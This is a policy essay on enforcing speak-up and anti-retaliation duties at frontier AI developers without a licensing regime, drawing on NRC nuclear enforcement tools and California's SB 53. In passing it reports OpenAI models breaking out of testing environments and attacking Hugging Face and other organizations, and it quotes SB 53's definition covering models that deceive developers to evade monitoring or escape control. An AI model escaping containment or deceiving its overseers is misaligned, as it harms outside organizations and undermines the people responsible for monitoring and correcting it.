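# Enforcing speak-up requirements on AI developers without a licensing regime

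## What a speak-up requirement is and what a license adds to it

A speak-up requirement is a legal duty on an employer to let staff raise safety concerns without reprisal. Such duties matter most where an accident can hurt people outside the workplace, because the first person to notice a fault often works for the company that would have to pay to fix it. The American nuclear power industry has one of the more developed versions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, forbids its licensees to punish workers for raising concerns. It also expects them to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which managers encourage staff to raise safety concerns, review them promptly, resolve them, and tell the person who raised them the outcome.

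Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) employ people in a similar position. Their evaluators and security staff see how a model behaves months before anyone outside does. But a company needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, and no American agency has that power over AI developers, so a speak-up requirement for AI has to be enforced some other way.

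### Two duties under one name

The term "speak-up requirement" covers two duties that people often treat as one. The first is not to retaliate by firing, demoting or otherwise penalizing a worker for raising a concern. The second is to maintain a workplace where people do raise concerns and somebody looks into them.

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company tells her manager that a test setup is unsound because the model can reach more of the network than the test plan assumes. Three days later, the company moves her to another project at the same pay and rank. A dated memo proves that management had decided on the move a month earlier, so a retaliation complaint would fail, and rightly, because the company did not move her for speaking up. But her colleagues have never seen the memo. They saw her object and then leave the project. Nobody explains the move or answers her objection, and the test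 runs as planned. The next evaluator who notices something odd keeps quiet, so the company has failed to maintain a workplace where people speak up, even though it obeyed the ban on retaliation.

The two duties require different evidence. A retaliation case depends largely on motive, so the parties argue over dates, emails and how the company treated other people who did the same thing. Motive is mostly irrelevant to the workplace duty, which depends on whether a group of people will speak. An investigator has to learn that from interviews, anonymous surveys, and records of which concerns came in and how long the answers took. Those records can be misleading, because a fall in the number of concerns may mean that there is less to worry about or that people have given up raising them.

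They also differ in who can complain. A fired worker can sue over lost salary, but the evaluator's silent colleague has lost nothing that a court could give back, and he may not even think of himself as silenced. The workplace duty will therefore probably go unenforced if enforcement is left to injured workers.

Employers can fairly object that the workplace duty is vague. Even a company that never fires people for speaking up cannot fully control what the remaining staff believe about a firing, and some firings are just. A workable duty therefore has to concern conduct: whether managers explained the decision as far as privacy allows, whether someone answered the original concern on its merits, and whether the company asked its staff if they still felt free to speak and acted on what it heard. The duty also cannot give staff a veto, since the person who raises a concern may be wrong, and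 managers may overrule it after hearing and weighing it.

### Why the question is live

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting that sweeping confidentiality terms kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not illegal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece in favor of federal legislation, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

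The signatories' objection shows a limit of any ban on retaliation, which protects employees only when they speak about the subjects it lists. The evaluator who worries about network access is not reporting a crime, so under a statute that covers only reports of lawbreaking, her employer could openly fire her for that objection.

Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near-impossibility of proving retaliation in such a case is itself a message to everyone still at the company. That is an advocate's inference about what the staff concluded, but the mechanism is the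 same as in the invented example and works whether or not OpenAI's account is true.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, published by The New York Times on September 29, reports that two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time, and the employees said the company added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, and other organizations. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety and took all security reports and concerns seriously. He pointed to its internal channels for reporting safety issues and conceded "a need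 to move faster" on security.

The two employees spoke up and got an answer, and nothing in that account involves punishment, so a ban on retaliation would have had no effect. The workplace duty would have had some effect, because the employees asked about monitoring and the reported answer was about the release schedule. The emails alone don't show whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack.

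Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected someone had leaked information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. The company fired them a week later. It says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled.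 Wang says the reason the company gave her was her repeated access to an executive's email. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

Under the ban on retaliation, the dispute is over why OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, and outsiders cannot resolve it from press statements. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also has a real interest in keeping its model designs secret, and employers ordinarily have rules against unapproved channels.

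Who is right about the firings matters less for the workplace duty. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three attributed the fear partly to the company's own communications about the dismissals, and said that employees no longer knew where they stood. This is secondhand testimony from people with a grievance. OpenAI, however, assured staff in an internal memo that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It gave the memo to the public radio network NPR, whose report KJZZ carried. The workplace duty would call for just such a memo, but only the staff could say whether they believed it, preferably to someone other than their employer.

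So far, politicians have done the asking. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of October 29 in which twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 31, had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Members of Congress writing on their own cannot compel an answer or enter the company's offices to interview current employees.

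### What a license gives a regulator

Under a licensing regime, an activity is unlawful without a regulator's permission, and the regulator can attach conditions to that permission, suspend it or revoke it. The permission matters for a speak-up requirement in four ways.

Under a licensing regime, companies must apply before they can operate, so the regulator knows who owes the duty before anything goes wrong. Without licensing, the legislature has to describe the companies it means to cover, as California's SB 53 does with a threshold of computing power, and each company first judges for itself whether it fits the description.

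A license usually lets the regulator's inspectors enter the site, read records and talk to staff routinely, without grounds to suspect a violation. This may be the most useful of the four for the workplace duty, since frightened employees make few complaints to investigate.

A license also carries conditions, which are binding terms attached to the permission. A regulator can write a condition to address a problem at one company. For instance, it could require that an outside firm survey the evaluation team every six months and that management answer each written concern within thirty days. If the company misses the deadline, it has broken the condition, and nobody has to prove bad motive or harm.

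Last, the regulator can stop the activity by suspending the license. A suspension costs the company whatever it would have earned by operating, whereas a fine costs it a fixed amount. Companies may therefore answer the regulator's letters promptly even if it hardly ever uses this power.

None of these is unique to licensing. Federal workplace-safety inspectors enter factories that hold no operating license from their agency, courts can order a company to stop an activity, and a settlement can contain terms as detailed as any license condition. A license changes the starting point, because a licensed company must keep its permission to operate, while an unlicensed one may operate until some authority establishes a reason to stop it. How much this difference contributes to getting people to speak up is an empirical question, and the nuclear record provides some evidence.

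### No license for frontier models

As of the start of December 2026, developers needed no such permission to train or release a frontier model in the United States. *United States*, an overview of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes a federal approach that relies largely on voluntary safeguards, with mandatory proposals that have yet to become law. The most prominent safeguard is an accord that the leaders of six companies signed with President Trump on September 29. It commits the companies to internal controls and external auditors, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) treats it as self-policing. Several states have imposed binding duties on developers who are already free to operate, including published safety frameworks and incident reports in California and, from 2028, annual audits in Illinois.

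Bills in Congress would change part of this. The FRONTIER Act, as summarized in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". One of its two lead authors was still reworking it as of December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a second bill, now in committee, that would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. Both bills would let the government order a stop without requiring developers to hold a license. The proposal closest to a true license is a federal charter for AI companies, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style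 Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes as a framework that nobody has yet introduced as a bill.

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific account of the security concern and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had also asked OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners.

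The US government can evidently halt a release within hours, and for those eighteen days Anthropic did need a license of a kind. But it was an export license that governed who could use two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train others. The Commerce Secretary's letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity. These commitments resemble license conditions, but none of them concerns an employee who objects to a test.

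### Five functions

To replace a license fully, a substitute has to perform five functions. The case of the evaluator who objected to the test setup illustrates each one.

1. Setting the duty. Someone with authority decides which companies the duty binds, which concerns it protects, and whether it stops at a ban on retaliation or extends to the workplace. Her objection reported no illegal act, so a narrow rule would leave her out.

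2. Detecting a breach. A worker who loses her job can report it, if she can afford the fight. Her colleagues' silence will not report itself, so someone has to go and look for it.

3. Compensating the worker. If the company really had moved or fired her for speaking, she would need her job back, or her lost pay, or damages. Kokotajlo's nearly $2 million in equity gives an idea of the sums at stake in this industry.

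4. Correcting the organization. A payment to one evaluator can leave in place the manager who ignored her and the procedure that let the test run without an answer. Correction means changing these, for example by setting up an employee concerns program, a channel outside the normal chain of management.

5. Verifying the correction. Someone independent of the company comes back months later and finds out whether the people on her old team now speak. Until somebody does that at OpenAI, outsiders have the company's assurance that its staff are free to object, and the word of three people it fired that they are not.

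## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces speak-up expectations

No NRC regulation requires companies to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. In its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), the agency told licensees and their contractors that such an environment is "expected, although not required by regulation". It asked them for no action or written reply. Of the two speak-up duties, only the ban on retaliation is legally binding on nuclear companies.

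The Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on a rule against retaliation, a policy statement, and its great power over the companies the statement addresses. It has no rule requiring a workplace where employees feel free to speak up that could be copied for AI.

### The rule that binds

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.7 bans retaliation at power reactors, and parallel sections cover other nuclear licensees. It applies to license holders and applicants, and to their contractors and subcontractors. It protects workers who report possible violations of nuclear law or NRC requirements to their employer or the NRC. It also protects workers who ask the NRC to act against the company, who testify before the NRC or Congress, or who refuse to take part in a practice they have told their employer is unlawful.

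An employer breaks the rule if it worsens a worker's pay, conditions or privileges at least partly because the worker did one of these things. A company with a legitimate reason for a demotion may still be in violation if the worker's protected activity was also a reason. The section also forbids employment agreements and settlements that would discourage workers from such activity. If Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at a reactor, a non-disparagement agreement could not lawfully have stopped him from reporting a safety violation to the regulator.

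This protection depends on a connection to some nuclear requirement. The connection is probably easy to make, because the NRC regulates so much of what happens in a plant, and the NRC notes that the Labor Department and the courts have read the protected activities broadly. An AI evaluator who thinks a test setup is unsound has no comparable body of technical rules to point to. A word-for-word copy of 50.7 in AI law would protect her much less than the original protects a reactor mechanic, unless the drafters also listed the concerns to be covered.

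The NRC uses the rule to punish employers. A worker who wants to get their job back or recover back pay has to file a separate complaint with the Labor Department under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act.

### What the NRC expects beyond the rule

The wider expectation comes from a policy statement, the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996). It grew out of a review the agency began in 1993, after questions about how it handled retaliation. The Commission reasoned that retaliation harms more than the worker who suffers it, because colleagues may keep quiet if they merely believe it happened.

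In a safety-conscious work environment, staff are encouraged to raise concerns, and those concerns get prompt review and feedback. The NRC also expects managers to rank concerns by their importance to safety. Because some people won't want to go to their own supervisor even in a good workplace, the NRC encourages companies to offer alternatives, such as a higher manager, the quality assurance group, an ombudsman or an employee concerns program. After comments on a 1995 draft, it clarified that companies don't have to set up any of these alternatives.

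When a worker alleges retaliation, the NRC expects senior managers to make sure that managers at the right level re-examine the decision. It also reminds companies to make clear to all employees that any action against the worker had legitimate reasons. In the earlier example of the evaluator, the company never told her colleagues about the dated memo that cleared it. A nuclear company that did the same would have complied with 50.7 but fallen short of the policy.

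The statement's most concrete suggestion, also voluntary, is a "holding period". While the company reconsiders the case or the Labor Department investigates it, the company keeps paying the worker, or restores his pay and benefits if it has already cut them. By doing so, the company concedes nothing about who is right. The aim is to keep his colleagues from seeing him lose his income while the dispute is unresolved.

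Licensees are also accountable for retaliation by their contractors. When it happens, the NRC considers action against both companies. In deciding how strongly to act against the licensee, the NRC looks at how closely the licensee supervised the contractor, whether it could have prevented the retaliation, and how it responded to the allegation.

### The standard that the NRC proposed and dropped

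In February 1997 the NRC asked for comments on a firmer approach. The agency would have defined the attributes of a good workplace, listed warning signs of a bad one, and set out remedies it could order when a company failed. L. Joseph Callan, then the agency's top staff official, described the proposal and its outcome to the Commissioners in SECY-97-260, *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997).

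The warning signs included a jump in harassment complaints and findings by the Labor Department or NRC investigators that workers had faced discrimination. A subtler sign was a rise in technical allegations to the NRC while few workers were using the company's own concerns program. This comparison helps because a low number of internal concerns can mean either that there are few safety problems or that workers aren't reporting them, and the second is more likely if workers are going to the regulator instead. But the comparison only works if there is a regulator that workers know about and trust enough to contact.

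Under the proposal, the NRC could have ordered a company to create an employee concerns program, pay for an independent survey with periodic follow-ups, set up an independent oversight group, or adopt a holding period. The agency also suggested an alternative that would have required every licensee, regardless of its record, to run regular surveys and offer a holding period.

The plan drew thirty-one comments, eighteen from companies with reactors and one from a union. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that the warning signs would lead to subjective judgments and that a compulsory holding period would intrude on management and probably fail in court. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a public interest group, also opposed the plan, arguing that the 1996 statement and rigorous enforcement of the existing rules would be enough. But the union, Local 97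 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, called the existing regulations inadequate. A consultancy, Cheney & Associates, thought the plan resembled earlier strategies that had failed because neither the government nor the companies respected them.

NRC staff recommended withdrawal. Callan argued that each case needed a flexible response and that the Commission already had the authority to issue orders about the work environment. On this view, the agency could still order surveys or oversight at a particular company without committing in advance to a standard for when it would do so. The industry's position implied that the NRC should wait for a proven case of discrimination, but the staff disagreed and wanted to keep watching for warning signs and step in early.

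The draft withdrawal notice also mentioned an indirect way to act against a workplace where people are afraid to report faults. An NRC rule known as Criterion XVI requires reactor companies to find and correct conditions that threaten quality. A plant where people are afraid to report faults will tend to leave them uncorrected, and the NRC can cite the company for that without proving that anyone was afraid. Detailed technical rules give the NRC this advantage, which a speak-up law for AI would lack unless another law required developers to track and fix the problems their staff find.

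Flexibility was reasonable for an agency with inspectors, investigators and the power to issue orders, but it is less clearly so for an authority that has to persuade a judge, who will want to know what standard the company failed to meet.

### Chilling-effect letters

The NRC's mildest tool is a letter, which it can send without first proving that a company broke a rule. When the agency has reason to think that staff at a site may be afraid to raise concerns, it can write to the company to ask what it intends to do, and publish the letter.

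Utility Dive, a trade publication, summarized one such case at PSEG, a New Jersey utility. A PSEG contractor had fired Robert Scull, a security manager at the Artificial Island nuclear complex, after he raised concerns about staffing practices that may have violated NRC rules. A federal jury awarded Scull $400,000 in compensatory damages. In a public letter, the NRC then held PSEG responsible for the contractor's actions and gave it 30 days to report how it would keep the firing from having a chilling effect. PSEG said that its employees do raise concerns and that it would "again reinforce" its expectation that they do so.

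The NRC acted after the jury had decided, so in this case the lawsuit established the facts. The damages compensated Scull but did nothing to reassure the guards and supervisors who had seen him go, and the NRC's letter addressed the effect on them. Still, PSEG's promise to reinforce an expectation is weak evidence that anyone at the site felt freer to speak afterwards.

A company that ignores such a letter does not automatically incur a penalty, but the NRC can respond with extra inspections, an investigation, or a demand for information, which formally obliges the company to answer so that the agency can decide whether to issue an order. Any public official could write a similar letter to an AI developer without special powers, as the House Democrats did to OpenAI, but the official would need a comparable way to follow up if the answer was poor.

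### Notices of violation and fines

The NRC has a more formal process for retaliation itself. A case can begin with a worker's allegation, an inspection, or a report from the company. The agency's Office of Investigations gathers evidence, and the company may get to argue its side at a conference before the NRC decides.

The NRC then assigns the violation a severity level, from IV, the least serious it formally cites, to I, the most serious. Most reactor violations go through a separate system that assigns them a color according to risk, but willful violations, including deliberate reprisals, always receive a severity level. The company gets a notice of violation and normally must reply in writing, explaining why the violation happened or why it disputes the finding, what it has corrected and with what results, what it will do next, and when it will be back in compliance. For violations at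 Levels I through III, the NRC may require the reply under oath.

The NRC may issue a fine with the notice. Its Enforcement Policy sets a base amount for each severity level and type of licensee. For a violation at Level I, II or III, the fine is zero, the base amount, or twice the base amount, unless officials use their discretion to depart from the formula.

The NRC adjusts the base fine according to how the company behaved. If the violation is at Level III, was not willful, and is the company's first serious one in about two years, the NRC considers only whether the company corrected it promptly and thoroughly. If it did, there is no fine; otherwise, it pays the base amount. In all other cases, the NRC also considers whether the company deserves credit for finding the problem. The company pays nothing if it earns credit for both finding and correcting the problem, the base amount if it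 earns credit for only one, and double the base amount if it earns credit for neither.

Suppose a supervisor demotes a mechanic for reporting a falsified test. If the company discovers this in its own review, restores the mechanic's rank and retrains the supervisor, it pays nothing under the formula. If the NRC discovers the demotion first and the company then corrects the problem, it will probably owe the base amount. If the NRC discovers it first and the company is slow to correct it, the company will owe double. The company therefore has a financial reason to look for retaliation before the government does, and the obvious way to look is to ask its staff.

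The maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation per day. According to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the maximum did not rise this year because a government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the October 2025 price data needed for the annual adjustment. The NRC can impose daily penalties when a company knew of a violation at Level III or above, had a clear chance to correct it, and failed to. At the maximum rate, the penalty for a year-long violation would be about $136 million.

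Actual fines are far below the maximum. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's digest of the agency's figures, counts 71 serious enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025. Twelve carried proposed fines totaling $203,400, which is less than the maximum for one violation on one day. The NRC proposed no fines against reactor licensees that year. It regards the large share of notices without fines as good news, because companies avoid fines largely by finding and fixing their own violations. The numbers could also reflect leniency, and the totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

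A company that disputes a proposed fine can ask the NRC to reduce or drop it. If the agency refuses, it issues an order imposing the fine, and the company may request a hearing on that order. The NRC can refer an unpaid fine to the Attorney General for collection.

When the NRC wants a licensee to stop an activity, it issues an order. It does not intend its fines to put a licensee out of business or leave it unable to operate safely. Because the NRC's fines are backed by this much heavier sanction, a fine of the same size should not be expected to have the same effect without it.

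### Mediation and confirmatory orders

After an investigation finds evidence of retaliation, the NRC and the company can try mediation instead of the ordinary process. A neutral mediator helps them agree on what the company will do, and the NRC writes the terms into a confirmatory order. The company consents to the order and waives its right to a hearing on it. If the company then misses a deadline or skips a training course that the order requires, the NRC can act on that violation without revisiting why somebody lost a job.

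The case of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin (EA-06-178) ended in an agreement. The company would revise its policy, train its supervisors and survey the plant's culture, and in return the NRC would take no further enforcement action.

One of those terms, a survey of the work environment, was among the remedies in the 1997 proposal that the NRC had declined to put into a standard. Here the agency obtained it by bargaining. No regulation required the other terms either, and a fine could not have secured them. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), which lists the July 2026 changes to the staff's enforcement handbook, one of the agency's interests in mediation is to get more comprehensive corrective action than ordinary enforcement would produce. That is the NRC's reason to give up a fine, particularly a small one.

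Under this bargain, the NRC gives up the chance to establish formally and publicly that the company retaliated. The worker's own remedy is separate, so the company may train its supervisors while he is still out of a job. A single survey is also weak evidence of whether people will speak up two years later, when the supervisors may have changed and the plant may be behind schedule.

The confirmatory order seems to be the easiest of the NRC's tools to reproduce without a license. It lists a company's promises, and an authority can punish the company for breaking them. A court-approved settlement works the same way. Without a license, though, a company might lack the motive to agree. A nuclear company has that motive because it is negotiating with the agency that decides whether it may operate, and it will need that agency's approval for many other things later.

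### Orders against individual managers

The NRC can also act against the person who retaliated. Under its rules on deliberate misconduct, it can send individuals a notice of violation or issue an order against them. Morgan Lewis notes that such an order can bar someone from the industry for a fixed period or permanently. The NRC's Enforcement Manual (2024) also provides for orders that require the person to notify the agency of new employment.

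This can deter a manager who would not personally pay the company's fine. A plant director may think it worth $200,000 of the utility's money to get rid of a troublesome engineer, but he is much less likely to think it worth losing his own career.

The ban depends heavily on licensing, even when the manager holds no license. The NRC can exclude him from "NRC-licensed activities" across the country because every company that runs a reactor needs the agency's permission. If he defies the order, both he and his employer risk enforcement action. An industry without licenses has no equivalent list of activities, so a government would need a statute or court order to define one. Fines on individuals would be easier to arrange, although an employer might agree to reimburse the person fined.

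Workers who raise concerns can also be sanctioned for their own misconduct. The July 2026 changes to the Enforcement Manual added a topic on action against people who made an allegation and had themselves engaged in deliberate misconduct. For example, someone who reports a falsified record may have helped falsify it. Such people may stay silent if they expect punishment, or report mainly to protect themselves if they expect immunity, so the agency has to weigh both risks.

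### Conditions, suspension and revocation

The NRC's most severe sanctions are modifying, suspending or revoking a company's license. A modification might require outside oversight of the company's employee concerns program. The company may ask for a hearing, but the NRC can make an order effective immediately when it judges that safety requires it. A company that continues to operate despite a suspension is breaking the law.

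A violation of 50.7 can in principle be grounds for any of these, but the ordinary test for a shutdown is stricter. In a draft of its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2012) wrote that it may demand a shutdown if a violation leaves the public without adequate protection, or if the company's controls have failed so badly that its ability to provide that protection is in doubt. A frightened workforce does not obviously meet either condition. To close a plant over workers' silence alone, the NRC would presumably have to argue that the company could no longer find and fix dangerous faults because nobody would report them.

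That argument is easier to make when dangerous faults have already been found, which may be why the best-known work-environment cases, Millstone, Watts Bar and Davis-Besse, involved plants with other serious problems. For ordinary complaints, the NRC can threaten to add conditions to a license much more credibly than it can threaten to revoke it.

The NRC's milder enforcement tools also depend partly on the license. The agency may impose fines for, among other violations, a breach of "any requirement for which a license may be revoked". Licensing thus helps define what the agency can fine a company for, and gives the company a reason to take the fine seriously. A legislature could authorize fines without reference to a license, but it would have to list the finable offenses itself.

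### What stands in late 2026

The NRC still had its 1996 policy statement on its website in June 2026, and its *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page, which explains the expectation, still cites that statement and the 2005 guidance. In a notice at the top of the page, the agency says it is rescinding or revising guidance posted there to comply with two executive orders. The notice gave some reason to think that the policy would be withdrawn, but the orders concern diversity programs and gender. In the meantime, the agency is treating as rescinded only guidance on those subjects that conflicts with the orders.

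The enforcement rules have changed a little. In February, the NRC (2026) revised its Enforcement Policy on subjects including lost radiation sources, spent fuel storage and actions against individuals, but it listed no changes on discrimination. The July changes to the Enforcement Manual clarified when the agency would consider a fine in a discrimination case. The NRC keeps its instructions for chilling-effect letters in another staff handbook, the Allegation Manual, so it could presumably rewrite them without a formal rulemaking.

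Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to modernize its regulations, is a more serious source of uncertainty. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported in September that the agency had proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing and oversight rules for existing and new reactors. The rewrite has no effect until the NRC adopts it. The agency has also finished a narrower rule on reusing test data from government reactor projects, which it calls the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). If that description is right, the rewrite had not changed 50.7 before that rule. The Enforcement Policy may also change, because the Commission has told its staff to propose any revisions the order requires (Morgan Lewis, *SECY-24-0009 Explained*, 2025).

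The NRC's capacity to use its enforcement tools has changed more than the tools themselves. In February, NRC staff recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours at a nuclear plant by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). On March 26 the NRC (2026) approved a streamlined oversight process. It said the process would preserve strong, independent oversight and reflected the industry's high level of safety. FedScoop reports unusually high attrition among the agency's staff and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

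Lost inspection hours are hard to make up for in enforcing the workplace duty, although cutting hours that were wasted need not make oversight worse. In 2005 the NRC said its staff used two sources to judge whether workers felt free to speak, the allegations it received and its inspectors' findings. Allegations come from people who have already decided to speak, so the agency relies on its inspectors to notice those who have not.

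## The case for state law and attorneys general

State attorneys general can already enforce laws that bind AI developers, even though they have no inspectors inside the companies. Since January 1, 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers and required the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports. New York's older whistleblower law protects more people, and the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Connecticut has also adopted rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers. These duties apply whether or not a developer has sought government permission to train a model.

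An attorney general can also use laws that predate AI. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September. His suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

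Unlike any proposal that needs Congress, state enforcement relies on powers that officials already have and are using. An attorney general can demand documents, sue, and negotiate a settlement that a court will enforce, all without a new agency. However, a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act could displace the state rules.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to every "frontier developer" (anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations). A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. A non-disparagement agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign therefore could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making such a disclosure to the attorney general.

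A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include the loss of control over a model, if this kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if this causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

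The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, or that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules. She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing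 something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The evaluator told her manager that a model could reach more of the network than the test plan assumed. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and her manager is someone she may tell. But she would struggle to show that a gap in a test setup gave her reasonable cause to expect fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage. She would have a better chance if her company had published a promise to isolate dangerous models during tests. Then the faulty setup would break the company's safety framework, which would violate the act, and she could report the violation without estimating casualties.

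An employee's protection also depends on whom she tells. Before OpenAI fired three of its staff, it suspected that someone had leaked information to an outside safety researcher, and SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to such a researcher. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, and that the act's term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. An employee who privately answered the House Democrats' questions about the firings would therefore be taking a risk.

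Without a licensing agency's list of applicants, it isn't always obvious which companies the act covers. As of January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. It counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, a category that also requires annual revenue above $500 million. A year of bigger training runs has probably lengthened the list. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

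### The anonymous channel

Besides banning retaliation, SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger or a violation. The developer must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in the report.

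This part of the act is closest to the workplace duty. When the two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, they got an answer about the release schedule. If they had used a channel of this kind and their warning had met the act's threshold, the company would have had to tell them each month what it was doing about monitoring. The directors would also have seen the warning and the reply. That could matter a good deal in a company where the executives who receive a complaint also set the launch date.

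The act requires only large frontier developers to provide the channel, though the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) attributes the duty to every frontier developer. All frontier developers do have to notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending one each year and getting each employee to acknowledge it.

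The channel has some weaknesses. LawAI points out that the act never explains what makes a process "reasonable", so a company could have it run by its own lawyers, who work for the company rather than the employee. Companies will often be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people may use the channel, and the act doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. An employee whose sincere belief lacked reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the act if her employer punishes her.

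A company could write "still under review" in every monthly update for a year and arguably comply, since the act requires it to report its actions but not to take any. No outsider checks whether the updates address the concern.

### How a retaliation case would run

A covered employee who sues must first show, on the balance of the evidence, that her protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. It need not have been the only or main reason. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons.

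The memo dated a month before the evaluator's objection would probably meet that standard. A company with only a manager's recollection that the move had been under discussion would probably lose. The rule gives employers a reason to write down personnel decisions when they make them. It helps most with the problem Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which everyone suspects a reprisal but nobody can prove the motive.

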